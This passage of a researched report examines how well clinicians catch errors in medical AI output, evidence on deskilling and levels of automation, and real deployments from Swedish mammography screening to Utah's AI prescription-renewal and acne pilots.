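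Later results are somewhat better for doctors working with AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors get training or when the AI is part of a collaborative workflow. The study's own simulation, in which AI made suggestions while the doctor was still talking to the patient, showed signs of over-reliance.

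AI working alone has moved further ahead of physicians. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The AI and generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

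Those numbers compare the AI with physicians who weren't reviewing its answers, but they indicate how good a reviewer would have to be. Suppose a reviewing physician caught 36% of the AI's errors on the hard cases, the same as the physicians' overall accuracy. The AI is wrong on 17 of 100 cases, so the physician would correct about six. The review would lower accuracy if the physician also replaced more than about six of the AI's 83 right answers, or 7%, with wrong ones. The students in the prescribing experiment rejected 8% of correct alerts, and the Indonesian doctors rejected 29% of correct risk assessments.

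### What simulated cases leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, in which someone has usually written the case, decided which facts matter and made sure there is a right answer. Microsoft's design is more realistic than a fixed vignette because the AI and the physicians had to ask for information, but someone still had to supply the answers. In an emergency department, a doctor can also learn things that are not in the chart, as when the stroke patient's wife mentions his warfarin.

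Results on cases chosen for their difficulty are also weak evidence about ordinary practice, where many patients have a common illness or nothing serious. An AI that is excellent at rare diseases might order too many tests for these ordinary patients.

In the experiments with deliberately wrong advice, often 30% to 50% of the key suggestions were wrong, which exaggerates the total harm that wrong advice would do in practice. It is less clear whether clinicians would catch a larger or smaller share of the errors in practice. A participant who notices one absurd suggestion may become suspicious of the rest, while a clinician whose tool makes one mistake in 200 cases might go for days without seeing one and could easily stop looking. But doctors may be more careful when a real patient's life is at stake than when they are answering a survey, and a pharmacist or nurse may catch what the doctor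 misses.

Evidence from real care is thin and mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting as a result. This suggests that clinicians caught about 75% of the errors, a higher rate than in most of the experiments. An electrocardiogram is quick to check because the tracing is on the same page as the computer's label.

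*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers trained a classifier to tell whether a doctor's notes were written with the chatbot's help, and it did little better than chance. They regard this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. The result is reassuring about copying, but the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's output, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have caught them.

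### A safeguard or a source of errors?

The case for review is strongest when the clinician has information that the AI lacks, when the output is quick to check, or when the AI is no better than the clinician. Even the weaker review in the stroke example, which caught 40% of errors, spared 20 patients, and few hospitals would give that up to save a few minutes. The most dangerous errors may also be the easiest to recognise.

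The opposite argument is that reviewers can also reject correct outputs. The same reviewer would cancel that benefit by wrongly overruling the AI on just over 2% of the strokes it finds. The hospital would probably not notice, because nobody separately counts the correct advice that doctors reject.

The same neurologist might be excellent at checking whether a patient takes a blood thinner but poor at checking a program's measurement of dead brain tissue. Asking the neurologist to approve both with one signature would combine a useful review with a harmful one. A hospital could find out which reviews help by recording both kinds of mistake for each task, but most experiments so far have measured only one kind.

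## Do people perform worse when more is automated?

Most experiments on people reviewing AI output last a single session, and the participants can still do the task themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge worried about people who had worked alongside a machine for years. She wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and human operators stepped in when something went wrong.

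Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is often left with the hardest part, taking over in an emergency. Emergencies demand more skill than routine work, but the operator has had little chance to practise. Manual skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need, so an operator who was once an expert may be close to a beginner again when an emergency happens.

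An operator who takes over from automation in an emergency also knows less about what has been happening. People who run a plant by hand know what it has been doing and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge noted that some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. Researchers now call this knowledge situation awareness, which in a hospital means a person's current understanding of the patient, the task and what the software is doing. A nurse who takes over from an automatic insulin pump, for example, has to work out from the records that the patient has needed more and more insulin. The pump can mask this trend by raising the dose to keep the patient's blood sugar normal until it can no longer compensate.

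Watching the machine is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. If a hospital buys a program because it makes better decisions than doctors, it is unclear how a doctor is supposed to recognise its bad decisions, a task Bainbridge called "impossible".

### What 18 experiments found

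Bainbridge did not measure how large these effects are. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to help while it worked and to do more harm when it failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect: "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

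Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with fully manual work at the bottom. They then ranked the same conditions by how well people did, and gave two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two such rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

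Three systems make three pairs, and τ is 1 if the more automated system did better in every pair, −1 if it did worse in every pair, and 0.33 if it did better in two and worse in one. The researchers averaged τ for each outcome across the experiments that measured it.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average τ | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
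| Performance when people return to manual work after a breakdown | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

All four averages are in the expected direction. Three are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and workload just misses it. However, the tests were one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, and only the benefit while the automation works would still be significant.

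The averages also don't measure the size of an effect. A τ of −0.337 after a breakdown means that performance tended to rank lower in the more automated conditions, whether the gap was small or disastrous, not that people did 34% worse. The situation-awareness result can't show that poor awareness caused errors of commission and omission, because the researchers counted those errors as signs of poor awareness.

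### Is there a boundary at the choice of action?

Six of the experiments compared automation that supports analysis with automation that also supports the choice of action. In these, the average τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for the return to manual work. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people are much more vulnerable to a breakdown once they stop choosing actions themselves, perhaps because choosing keeps them aware of the situation.

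This would be the most useful finding for a hospital, because it would mean the danger begins when a program goes from reading the stroke patient's scan to recommending alteplase. But the figure of −0.90 comes from only two experiments, both by overlapping teams in Berlin, because the other four did not measure how people performed when they returned to manual work.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) asked 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Some students worked by hand, and the rest had one of three aids. The first aid diagnosed faults, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third, the most automated, carried out those actions once the student had confirmed them.

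In this experiment, students had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most automated aid, which took over the actions. That is one step later than the proposed boundary. Automation bias did not depend on which aid the students had. A hospital would be unwise to assume that the danger begins when software makes recommendations, or that software which stops at analysis is safe.

### The dispute over expert operators

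Of the 18 experiments, 14 tested students and four tested military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots. None tested practising clinicians. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, looked at the four non-student experiments separately and found little support for the trade-off. They suspect that it applies to simple laboratory tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, and that complex work is fundamentally different.

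This criticism is partly right. But only one of the four experiments, the one with air traffic controllers, measured the return to manual work, so there was hardly any evidence either way. Jamieson and Skraaning's table also leaves out a result from the pilot experiment. As Manzey and his co-authors describe it, the pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse with either aid than with none, and worst with the one that recommended an action. These were professionals in a realistic simulator, and following wrong advice is closer to a doctor's problem than a complete breakdown of the automation is.

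Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room, both by hand and with three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures or reduce their workload, but it did improve their situation awareness.

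Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their main objection was that the procedure system never failed. The failure was a plant valve that did not close, and working software might well help a crew deal with that. They also disputed the measure of situation awareness, which was based on operators' judgments of how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

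They also pointed out that the simulation did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, possibly too few to detect a real difference. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism, said the reply had misrepresented their work on one point, and stood by their conclusion. The debate continued in 2024.

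Wickens and colleagues seem to be right about the valve, but the simulation is still relevant to hospitals because a patient can deteriorate while the software works properly. Suppose an agent correctly guides a team through stroke treatment and the patient then starts to bleed. The team has to notice the change in the patient, much as the crews had to notice the valve. The nuclear results are mildly reassuring about that case, but not about an agent that misreads the scan, because the crews' procedure system was never faulty.

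The benefit of automation while it works is the result most likely to carry over to clinicians, since it was the strongest and most consistent. More automation could also plausibly make clinicians perform worse when it fails, especially those who work alone with one program, as radiologists often do. An operating team is more like a control-room crew because several people can notice a problem. Nobody has good grounds for estimating how much worse performance would be in either setting.

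### Can experienced doctors lose their skills?

All of these experiments were too short to test Bainbridge's claim that skills fade. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey didn't measure whether they had lost any, and most of the direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy.

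In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. It is a useful measure of skill because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI tools in these studies mark suspected growths on the live video, and the doctor decides what to do about each mark.

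*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool was on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

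The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

Other things also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have been seeing different patients and working faster, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could happen if their early rates were partly due to chance.

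The detection rate was also puzzlingly low in colonoscopies with the AI switched on, at 25.3% compared with 28.4% before the doctors had any AI. This difference was not significant after adjustment. But randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so something else may have lowered the rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit because exposure to AI had already made the doctors in them worse at working unaided.

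The speed of the change is another reason for doubt. The researchers argue that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months, so a general drift over time can't explain the result. By the same reasoning, a few months of using AI should not erase abilities built over an average of nearly 28 years. A lapse in attention fits the timing better, and doctors might recover from it quickly.

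Sánchez's October 2026 review found direct evidence of clinical skill loss only in the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial published that June, looked for the same effect and did not find it. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The figures below are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

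| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after AI than before it, once the researchers adjusted for patient differences where needed. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a smaller drop than the Polish one.

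The two results may be compatible. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. Any loss in detection could therefore be mostly in small growths. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI altogether, which gave them time to get used to searching for themselves again, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without it.

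A three-year study in Japan is also reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas got better. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the study covered only one centre and that the research team included developers of the AI.

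The Japanese data also raised the concern that AI may make doctors worse while it is switched on. In a 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East noted that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggested that the AI's marks draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across. They thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a likelier explanation. That seems plausible, since a growth of that size is hard to overlook, but the study was not randomised and can't settle the question.

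Together, these studies suggest that experienced doctors who use this kind of tool are unlikely to suffer a large and lasting loss of skill. But the studies are a weak test of Bainbridge's argument, because the doctors kept doing the task themselves, guiding the camera and looking at the whole bowel even with the AI on. When a hospital lets software clear normal X-rays, its radiologists stop reading those images, and no comparable study has measured how this affects their skill.

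### Doctors who never learn the skill

An experienced doctor who has grown careless may improve after a few weeks of practice, but a doctor who trained with AI from the start may never have learned the necessary skills. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

The only direct comparison in colonoscopy so far suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute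 longer looking, although the time was missing for 38% of examinations.

With only three doctors in each group, one unusually good or careless doctor could account for much of the difference. Having 6,000 patients doesn't solve this problem, because the question is about doctors. The less experienced Norwegian doctors improved while they had AI but showed no clear lasting gain. A tool that points out growths during an examination could plausibly teach trainees a little, by showing them straight away what they have missed. A program that does the whole task would not teach in this way.

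Some missing skills may not matter. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery did not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says, they rarely need to, because they can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

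The comparison works for skills that only serve as a backup, but a doctor who reviews AI output still uses the skill that the AI automates every day. A surgeon who has never opened an abdomen can still see bleeding on the screen, while a radiologist who has never learned to read scans alone may be unable to tell when the program is wrong.

The invented stroke example suggests that lost skill does more harm while the AI is working than when it is unavailable. The AI misses 5% of strokes, and clinicians who rely on it catch 40% of those errors. Suppose the AI is unavailable for 10 of 1,000 patients with strokes, and clinicians without enough practice miss 30% of strokes on their own instead of 20%. That adds one missed stroke. If the same lack of skill means they catch only 20% of the AI's errors in the other 990 patients, that adds about ten more. A hospital that planned only for outages would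 therefore overlook most of the added harm. Even with both losses, the hospital would miss about 43 strokes in total, compared with 200 if skilled clinicians worked without AI.

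## What has happened when AI took over part or all of the work?

Hospitals and health programmes have handed tasks to software and measured the results. Arrangements range from the most cautious, in Swedish breast screening, where a radiologist still reads every scan, to the least cautious, in Utah, where companies plan to let software send prescriptions to a pharmacy before any doctor has checked them.

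### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but it never cleared a scan by itself.

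The trial covered 105,934 women aged 40 to 74, half of them in a comparison group whose scans were read by two radiologists without AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI arrangement cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers. The ASCO Post adds that false positives did not increase. The drop in workload is close to what one would expect if a tenth of scans score 10 and get two readings while the rest get one. The average scan would then get 1.1 readings instead of 2, which is 45% less work.

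Finding out what a single reading misses took longer. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that is diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

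The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and they succeeded by a small margin, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The 12% reduction reported in headlines is the middle of this range, not an established benefit.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. By these figures, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, but interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found within two years without AI. Some may have been dangerous cancers that radiologists caught early, and others may never have harmed anyone. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or larger than 2 centimetres (38 compared with 48), as expected from earlier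 detection, but these numbers are small.

The trial tested the scores and the marks together, so it's unclear which of them helped. As the experiments on automation bias suggest, radiologists may well have overlooked some cancers that the AI didn't mark, but the trial's totals include any such losses and were still no worse. According to ecancer, the researchers argue that the findings could justify using AI in screening, especially where staff are short. The findings support that argument only for AI used with a radiologist, because the trial did not test AI alone.

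An earlier Swedish study came closer to that. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower et al., 2023), two radiologists and an AI program read the scans of 55,581 women. The two radiologists together detected 250 cancers, one radiologist plus the AI detected 261, and the AI alone would have detected 246. But radiologists discussed every suspicious scan before they recalled a woman, so even the AI-only figure includes human judgment. Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm, where the study took place, has since replaced one of its two readers with AI.

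### How software decides which cases to keep

In MASAI, the score only determined the number of readers. A similar score can let software close a case by itself, which IMDRF calls conditional autonomy. The software first checks whether the case is within its limits and refers it to a clinician if not, for example because the image is blurred or the patient is too young. It then scores the remaining cases, closes those below a threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

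The exclusions cover only problems the developers foresaw. The threshold depends on the software's own estimate, so if the AI confidently gives a cancer a low score, the rule will not prevent the mistake.

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancer, and lets the AI clear the 40% of scans with the lowest scores. Those 40,000 scans contain 12 cancers. Radiologists still read the scans containing the other 588 cancers, or 98%. If two radiologists would otherwise have read every scan, the programme saves 80,000 of its 200,000 readings.

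The programme may lose fewer than 12 detections, because radiologists miss cancers too. If they would have found half of the 12, the loss is six. They also have 40% fewer scans to read and might read the rest more carefully. If they found one more in every hundred of the other 588 cancers, that would make up for the loss.

The AI clears the easiest scans first, so each further step in the threshold saves the same number of readings but misses more cancers than the one before. The 40% row is the example above, and the other rows use similar invented numbers.

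| Share of scans cleared | Cancers among them | Readings saved | Readings saved per extra cancer cleared, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 40,000 | 13,333 |
| 40% | 12 | 80,000 | 4,444 |
| 60% | 36 | 120,000 | 1,667 |
| 80% | 96 | 160,000 | 667 |

The last column is the useful one for choosing a threshold. At 60%, the programme saves an average of 3,333 readings for each cancer cleared, but the step from 40% to 60% saves only half as many for each additional cancer cleared.

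A change in the population can make the same threshold more dangerous. If the programme starts to invite women at higher risk, 1,200 of every 100,000 might have cancer. The AI would still give low scores to 2% of the cancers, so it would clear 24 of them instead of 12, for almost the same saving.

A new scanner could cause a less obvious problem if its images made all the scores drift down. Suppose the same threshold now clears 50,000 scans, with 30 cancers among them. The programme saves another 20,000 readings, and a manager who watches only the workload will think the software has improved. Having the AI clear the lowest-scoring 40% of scans, whatever their scores, would deal with the drift. But in a clinic where most patients are ill, this rule would force the software to clear people it had rated as high-risk.

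### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Results for chest X-rays depend heavily on the patient population. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran ChestLink, the product that reports normal X-rays by itself, on past X-rays of 1,529 adults from four Danish hospitals. Specialists had judged 429 normal and 1,100 abnormal. The software cleared 120 of the normal ones, 7.8% of the total, and would have left nearly all the rest to radiologists.

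It also cleared 10 of the abnormal X-rays, so its sensitivity was 99.1%, but those 10 were one in 13 of the 130 X-rays it cleared. The researchers classed one of them as critical. If only 5% of the patients had had abnormal X-rays, as might happen in routine checks of healthy workers, the same error rates would have meant about one abnormal X-ray in every 590 cleared. The product would also have saved much more work, because it would have had more normal X-rays to clear.

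The radiologists' reports had missed about 28% of the abnormal X-rays, although some of those findings may have been too minor to mention. On accuracy alone, the case for letting the software clear these X-rays is fairly good. But the study used old images and no patient's care depended on the result, so it could not show what happens when no radiologist has looked at an X-ray and a doctor tells a breathless patient it was normal.

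### Eye screening for people with diabetes

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment can save a person's sight. With IDx-DR, the eye-screening system that the FDA authorised for primary care, a staff member photographs the retina. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year, without an eye doctor looking at the photographs first.

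*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that led to the software's authorisation. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre. The software detected more than mild retinopathy in 87.2% of the people who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It could not give a result for about 4%, who would need to see a specialist.

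In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software would miss about 13 of them and refer 84 people unnecessarily. A specialist soon corrects an unnecessary referral. A patient the software misses may wait a year for the next test, but the disease usually progresses slowly enough for that test to help.

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) measured a different benefit, getting more patients examined, in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. They randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI eye exam during their clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group had the exam, compared with 22% of the referral group. If the software is about as accurate in young people as in adults, it would find nearly 90% of cases when everyone is examined. If only 22% of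 patients went to an eye doctor, even a doctor who missed nothing would find only 22% of cases.

The results were worse in Thailand, where nurses at 11 clinics used a similar system from Google. The software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the room was too bright (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*). Rejecting doubtful images is a sensible precaution, but the patients then had to travel to a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part.

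### Insulin pumps that set their own rate

An automated insulin pump acts on the body, whereas eye-screening software only makes a referral. People with type 1 diabetes wear a sensor that measures their glucose, and a program raises or lowers the flow of insulin every few minutes. The wearer still enters meals into the pump. A clinician helps choose the settings but can't approve each dose, so the wearer supervises the pump from day to day.

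The *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) compared 112 people using an insulin pump that adjusted itself automatically with 56 using a glucose sensor and a pump without this automation. The automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, about two and a half extra hours a day, while the other group's stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin.

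In 2024 the FDA announced a recall of a phone app for pumps made by Tandem Diabetes Care. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery and could shut the pump down early. By mid-April 2024 the company had received 224 reports of injuries and no reports of deaths. A trial of the dosing program would not have revealed the fault, because it was in the accompanying app.

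### Prescription renewals in Utah

The systems described so far work from an image or a sensor reading, but renewing a prescription also requires a conversation. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, under an agreement that temporarily waives some state rules. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), 192 drugs are approved for the pilot.

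The AI checks which drug the patient takes, asks about side effects and whether the drug still works, and looks for allergies and interactions. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change the treatment or handle controlled substances. It has to pass a case to a doctor if the information conflicts or the case is too complex. The plan has three phases, which the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes:

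- **Phase one:** a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** the renewal goes out first, and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards.
- **Phase three:** clinicians review only a random sample.

The pilot therefore starts at level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale and moves to A3. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two differently, reporting that the company checks only 10% of cases. A doctor who reviews every renewal can still phone the patient about a mistake, but a 10% sample would miss nine mistakes in ten.

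In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor asked for more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these.

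Of every 1,000 requests, 720 were recommended for renewal. The first doctor hesitated over about 65 of these, and about 22 satisfied neither doctor. The 97% figure is biased upward because the second doctor saw only the cases where the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse.

The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a blood thinner, the doctor would probably approve the renewal too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers this problem and examines whether the AI should be required to have access to the patient's existing health record. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, lists better record requirements and outside validation of the data among the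 pilot's improvements.

Automation bias weakens phase one as both a safeguard and a test, since a doctor who accepts an AI mistake also makes the AI more likely to qualify for phase two. Phase one would be a better test if doctors recorded their own decisions before seeing the AI's.

The test was also small. At first the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions. Even if doctors had found no dangerous errors in those 250, the true rate of such errors could have been as high as about 1.2%. With 192 drugs on the list, many would hardly have come up. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It has also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, from the list.

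Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would move the threshold, as in the screening example, and avoid some needless referrals, but it could also let through renewals that a doctor should have stopped. The state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients. But when the pilot began, Doctronic charged $4 per renewal and offered a free video visit with a doctor if the AI did not clear the request (Medical Economics, 2026), so each visit would have cost the company money.

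Doctors' groups objected early. The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day because doctors were still approving every renewal. This reason was fair for phase one, but the board mainly worried about renewals without a doctor.

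About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found some weaknesses. In mid-July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing all the renewals, though the company expected to automate them fully soon. The results so far therefore show how the AI performs when doctors review its work, which is a much easier test than the pilot was designed for. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and the state can extend it by one year up to twice.

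A second company, Legion Health, plans to have AI start renewing psychiatric prescriptions in Utah by the end of 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that the pilot will cover stable patients who want the same dose of a drug such as a common antidepressant. A clinician will check each of the first 250 requests. People's moods can change a lot between renewals, so safety will depend heavily on whether the AI can tell that a patient is no longer stable.

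### AI that starts a treatment

Utah has gone further in a pilot for acne, which the company Nolla Health launched in autumn 2026. Adults send photographs of their face and answer questions, and an AI diagnoses acne and prescribes a cream or gel. The AI can only choose from treatments that the company approved in advance. It must stop or refer the patient if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

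ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a three-stage pilot. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

The state's own description is stricter at the start, requiring two independent doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage, and looser later, with weekly and then monthly reviews. To move to the next stage, the AI's decisions must match doctors' decisions in at least 95% of cases, and it must never have missed one of the exclusions. After a severe adverse event, a doctor would again review every prescription.

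The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the pilot to run for 12 months. Nolla reports that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. Acne is a fairly safe condition to try this on, because patients can see whether the cream works and can stop if it irritates their skin. But some of the exclusions depend on the patient's answers, and the AI also has to recognise when a spot isn't acne, which is harder than choosing a cream.

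Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that three new pilots, including Nolla's, could eventually provide care without human review. The other two, for refills and pelvic-floor exercises, had not begun by early October. Utah also asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

These are exceptions, and most clinical agents still work under close supervision. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States in late 2025. They found that companies sell agents as autonomous while safety, regulation and fear of liability keep them under near-total human oversight. There are also technical reasons for caution. The paper cites research on medical systems made of several agents, where agents that rarely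 invented facts alone did so at rates of nearly 14% when each depended on another's output. It also cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations covered how agents behave over time.

### What the successful cases share

The systems with good results each do a narrow task with a measurable answer, such as whether a woman has cancer or how much glucose is in the blood. Their makers also defined which cases to exclude and what happens when the software can't do the task.

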